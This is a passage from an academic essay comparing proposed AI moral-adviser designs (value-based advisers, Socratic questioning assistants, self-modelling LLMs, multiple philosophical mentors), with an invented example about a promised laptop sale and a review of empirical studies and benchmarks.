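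In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea of a system that would take in your moral criteria, gather the relevant facts, and tell you what you ought to do if those are your principles. Their first example is a person with an empty cup who cares about the environment but doesn't know what the cup is made of or what happens to the rubbish in each bin. This person has good values and lacks only facts and time. The system could also rank the alternatives. If you didn't know what your principles were, it could work them out by asking you about various cases, or you could choose a ready-made version, such as one set up by Catholic experts. A panel of moral experts would add filters so that nobody could get advice on killing or stealing.

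For the laptop, you might get this:

> You ranked keeping your word above making money. On that ranking, your best option is to sell to your uncle. The next best is to ask him to release you. Selling online without asking him comes last.

You have to supply the values beforehand and decide afterwards whether to take the advice. With the cup, that's easy. With the laptop, if you only rank promises above money, the system would favour your uncle whether the online offer was $300 or $20,000. You could fix this by telling it how much a promise like this one is worth to you. If you say $150, it will recommend your uncle when the online offer is $300, because keeping the deal costs you $100. It will recommend the online buyer at $2,000, because keeping the deal would then cost you $1,800. But choosing the $150 figure is most of the moral problem, and you would have done that in the settings before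 getting any advice.

As Giubilini and Savulescu reply, strange advice can make people think again. If the online offer rose to $360, the system would tell you to break your promise to your uncle. You might find that absurd and conclude that you had set too low a price on the promise, or that promises don't have prices at all. In their example, a utilitarian whose system advises giving away half of their income might settle on a third, or might decide not to be a utilitarian. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements reaching reflective equilibrium, and it would count as moral growth by most standards.

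But it happens only if the advice surprises you, and advice built from your own values usually won't. Lara and Deckers note that Savulescu and Maslen themselves accept that their system might encourage deference. Landes and colleagues add that users may feel they finished their moral work when they set the system up. Users may also trust the system more because people tend to think their own values are better than everyone else's.

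In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) see a dilemma in designing an AI adviser. If the system only makes users more consistent, it can't do much for those whose values are bad. If it pushes users towards better values, those who disagree must either obey it or stay as they are, and the system is then deciding rather than advising. This dilemma seems too strict, because the system could also persuade users with arguments.

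### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers wanted an adviser with no values built in by its designer or user. In their design, you answer first, the adviser questions you, and then you give the final answer. They compare the adviser to Socrates, who called himself a midwife because he helped other people give birth to their own ideas.

The assistant would draw on databases about science, language and logic, advice from experts in ethics, and sensors that monitor your body and surroundings. Lara and Deckers give it six functions. The laptop questions below are invented.

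| Function | What it might ask you |
|---|---|
| Checking facts | "You say he could easily find another one for $200. Have you looked?" |
| Clarifying concepts | "You say you never exactly promised. What would have counted as a promise?" |
| Testing logic | "Would you mind if he backed out because he had found a cheaper one? Why is this different?" |
| Testing plausibility | "Most people think a spoken agreement counts. Why doesn't yours?" |
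| Noticing your limitations | "It's 1 a.m. and you slept badly. Can this wait until tomorrow?" |
| Putting the decision into practice | "If you keep the deal, what will you tell the online buyer?" |

This leaves most of the work to you. You have to come up with an answer, defend it, and decide whether the questions have weakened it. If the assistant disappeared, you would at least have had some practice. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara names the assistant SocrAI and makes this practice the main purpose of its continuous questioning.

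Older teaching software did something similar without AI. One program that Lara and Deckers describe was about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. Every so often, the program asked them whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them something that might change their minds. A student who kept switching sides would have learned that each interview was swaying them, which they would not have seen if the program had asked only once, at the end.

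Landes and colleagues think the Socratic assistant is among the best candidates for an inspiration machine. But they also hold that moral growth requires better motives, and Lara and Deckers are least confident about that part. Lara and Deckers say the assistant can't correct a weak will or strong contrary emotions. They hope it will affect motives indirectly, because people can come to care about something after hearing a good argument for it, and because virtual reality could make distant people's lives more vivid. Both hopes are reasonable, but you could still answer all six questions well, conclude that the laptop should go to your uncle, and take the $300 anyway.

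### A model of yourself

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose iSAGE, an LLM trained on information about its user's life. They argue that our values change with experience and that we often learn what we value by seeing what we do. They think the earlier designs overlook this by assuming that people have fixed values and can find them by looking inwards.

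You would choose what iSAGE learns from, which might include your messages, social media posts, reflections on moral questions and records of your behaviour. It would then tell you what a person with your history tends to value and would probably do. It would also say how confident it is and what it based the answer on. The evidence in this reply about the laptop is invented:

> Over the past three years, you kept 11 of 12 informal agreements with relatives. Someone with that record would probably sell to your uncle. I'm only moderately confident, because keeping those agreements never cost you more than $30.

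This could be quite useful, because you might have forgotten the twelfth agreement or never noticed that keeping your word had always been easy. But it is a prediction of what you will do, not a reason to do it. If you had broken 11 of the 12 agreements, iSAGE would have to predict that someone like you would probably sell online. That prediction would be accurate, but it wouldn't justify the sale to your uncle.

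Giubilini and colleagues would answer that users are supposed to look at iSAGE's picture of their priorities and ask whether they like it. They describe Alex, who cares about her family but has taken a job with long hours. iSAGE detects the growing gaps between her family visits, suggests video calls before her next trips, and shows her that career has been displacing family among her priorities over the past year. Alex then has to decide for herself whether she wants that, because her data can't settle the question.

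Landes and colleagues also count iSAGE as an inspiration machine. Cristina Voinea co-wrote both papers. People might easily come to treat iSAGE as an authority, though, because few will feel able to dispute advice based on three years of their own messages. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge several risks. For example, someone who thinks of themselves as an environmentalist might give up after seeing how far they fall short, and a forecast of a person's character might become self-fulfilling. The system is hypothetical, and nobody has tested whether an LLM can give this kind of moral self-knowledge.

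### The trouble with questions

An AI adviser's questions can contain claims. This weakens the case for Socratic designs, which is that a question leaves the answer to you. Lara and Deckers list 14 questions their assistant might ask, and half of them begin with "Are you aware" or "Do you know" and go on to state something. "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" contains a judgment about your reasoning, and you have to check it as you would any other. Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than they would trust a human, because it lacks human failings. The more users trust it, the more likely they are to defer when it asks one of these questions.

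Even open questions can steer people, because someone has to choose which ones to ask. "How would your uncle describe this?" and "What could you do with another $100?" are both fair, but ten minutes on the first will probably leave you in a different mood from ten minutes on the second. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep the assistant from favouring particular values. But the assistant would also tell users when one of their values is uncommon, and in the early nineteenth century it would have said this to some opponents of slavery. Giubilini and colleagues add that testing everything for logical rigour may leave too little room for emotion.

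*Deflecting the Value Compass* gives some evidence that an AI can influence users even when it leaves the decision to them. In the 2026 experiment, 200 adults read dilemmas from people seeking advice, wrote their own advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Partway through, some chatted about a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a thinking partner, while the others read a fixed AI-written response. All participants decided for themselves what to write, but chatting, unlike reading, temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values that concern what happens to oneself more than what happens to others. A thinking partner may offer ideas as well as ask questions, so this wasn't a pure test of the Socratic method.

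An adviser can also use questions to avoid the issue. Suppose you have told it about the lunch, the price and the neighbour's laptop that your uncle turned down, and you ask what it thinks. If everything it has generated so far favours your uncle, replying "What do *you* think?" is a little evasive. Its questions will probably favour him too, and you can't allow for that unless it tells you which side it favours. Some teachers do something similar when they keep asking until somebody gives the answer they want.

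Sometimes it is dangerous to hold back an answer. If a teenager writes that a friend has swallowed a lot of pills and made them promise not to tell anyone, the adviser should say at once that they must break the promise and call an ambulance. If it first asks what promises are for, the delay could kill the friend. In less serious cases, which are more common, someone who has to reply to an employer in five minutes, or who has already spent a week going over the same arguments, may be better off with a clear view than with another thing to consider.

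People may not want to use such an adviser. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that it goes against the usual practice of building assistants that make life easier. Reflecti-Mate, a research chatbot for personal decisions, is a strict version. Its designers had it tell people who asked for a recommendation that it couldn't give advice (*Reflecti-Mate*, 2026). That works in a study, where participants have agreed to reflect, but at home a person who gets that reply can get a verdict from another chatbot in seconds.

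Questions can still help. They work best when people already have what they need to answer them, as you do with the laptop, since you were at the lunch and know your uncle. They work less well for someone like Peter, who can't see sexism unless it is blatant and will keep saying that a subtly sexist remark was fair, however often you ask him.

### Several advisers, or one that answers

Volkman and Gabriels like the Socratic idea but think Lara and Deckers have misunderstood Socrates, who was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian" and argued for his own views. Volkman and Gabriels propose several AI mentors, each trained on a different tradition of thought, such as a virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius. The mentors would argue with you and with one another, and you would decide what to conclude.

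In the laptop case, the virtual Epictetus might tell you that you can't control what your uncle feels or what the market pays, but you can control whether you keep your word. The virtual Confucius might ask what a person owes to a parent's brother. A utilitarian mentor might say that if the extra $100 would do you more good than the laptop would do him, you should tell him so and share the money. You can't defer to all of them at once, and Wolff's participants did look at the content of the advice when their advisers disagreed.

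Users can still defer to a favourite mentor, and those who want a particular answer will quickly learn which mentor gives it. Volkman and Gabriels accept that so many voices could make moral improvement harder, but they think making things harder is a philosopher's job. That may suit someone with time and a taste for argument better than someone who has to decide right away. They also say that whether such mentors would improve anyone is an empirical question. If one LLM simulated all the mentors, they might also disagree less deeply than they appeared to, because they would share the same training.

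A simpler option is to answer the question and give the reasons. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, criticised Savulescu and Maslen's system as too weak to guide behaviour. He proposed a reasoning engine that would give people arguments from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, which anyone who responds to reasons could find persuasive. An answer in this spirit might read:

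> I think you should sell to your uncle. You made a deal, and he stopped looking because of it. The best argument against this is that it was a casual conversation and $100 matters to you. If he hasn't made any plans around the laptop, I'd see nothing wrong with asking him to let you out of it.

An AI adviser can prompt reasoning with a short answer that openly states a view, a reason users can check, the best reason against it, and the fact that would change the answer. This takes about fifteen seconds to read, and users know which view to be suspicious of. Someone new to the subject could learn from it, but not from a question they can't answer. Landes and colleagues can accept such an answer as the output of an inspiration machine, since they allow assertions that users then examine.

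The main objection is that giving reasons had no detectable added effect in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* or in the laptop experiment, so many readers of the reply above may take in "sell to your uncle" and skim the rest. To address this, the designer could have the adviser ask for your view first, then give the considerations, and state its own view only if you still want it. You would then have to commit to a view before anyone else does, which seems to be the most valuable part of the Socratic design. In an emergency, the adviser would skip straight to the answer.

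### What the tests have measured

Researchers have begun to test LLMs against these proposals. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMAeval, a benchmark based on the idea that a moral assistant has to reason in two steps. It first works out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, then checks each possible action against that requirement. In the laptop case, the assistant would have to get from "loyalty" to "don't drop a relative because a stranger offers more", then see that selling online breaks this rule.

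They used OpenAI models to generate dilemmas and chains of reasoning, and had people with at least graduate-level education judge the reasoning. Then they tested 18 open-weight models, both on judging reasoning and on producing it. These are some of the results for producing it:

| Model | Worked out a convincing rule | Applied the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 97% |
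| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 90% |

Nearly all the models were worse at the first step. This matters for moral growth because people like Peter need help with that same step.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Galatolo and colleagues used another small model to mark the answers, and in tests it agreed with the human judges only 75% of the time. They also left out closed models and models trained to reason at length, so the scores provide very little evidence about the chatbots that most people use now. Since no users took part, the benchmark can show only that a model is able to supply good reasoning, not whether anyone learns from it.

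Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, come closer to comparing the designs. They gave LLMs different personas and held conversations about six moral scenarios. A persona modelled on a virtuous person did best overall. A "Guardian Angel" did best in bioethical crises, where it provided emotional support, and a Socratic persona was better at prompting reflection on existential dilemmas. This suggests that no single manner suits every problem. Adam, deciding about his father's life support, may need comfort before questions can help him. But the study compared how well the personas performed in conversation, and a persona can prompt much reflection without improving the person's judgement in the next case.

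Most evidence on whether questions teach more than answers comes from outside ethics. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research in which people became better at spotting flawed reasoning when an LLM framed its explanations as questions. It also notes that question-asking systems tend to increase engagement but often lack a way to produce further learning. The Turkish maths trial fits this fairly well, since hints avoided the harm of ready answers but didn't raise exam scores.

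Studies of moral advice also need a group that works without AI, because people who reason better after ten minutes with a Socratic chatbot may have benefited more from the time spent thinking than from the chatbot. The experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) sensibly separates these effects. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, some people spend seven minutes with an LLM instructed to ask questions without directing them. Others spend seven minutes writing about their position, using written instructions for the same exercises, and a third set watches an unrelated video. Nobody is given an answer, though, so the experiment can't compare asking questions with giving answers. The Reflecti-Mate study can't either, because it compared two versions of a chatbot that both avoided giving advice, and it relied on users' own judgments of how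 effective they were.

None of these studies measures moral growth. To measure it, researchers could have four groups use the same model with different instructions: ask questions only, answer with reasons, ask first and answer afterwards, or give a verdict without reasons. A fifth group would write alone for the same length of time. Some weeks later, all five groups would judge new cases and explain their judgments without AI.

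The researchers should also give people a choice that requires them to give something up, because people may learn to explain a reason without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a roughly similar result. People talked live with either an AI or a human adviser and preferred the AI, but neither adviser changed what they did when their choices had real stakes.
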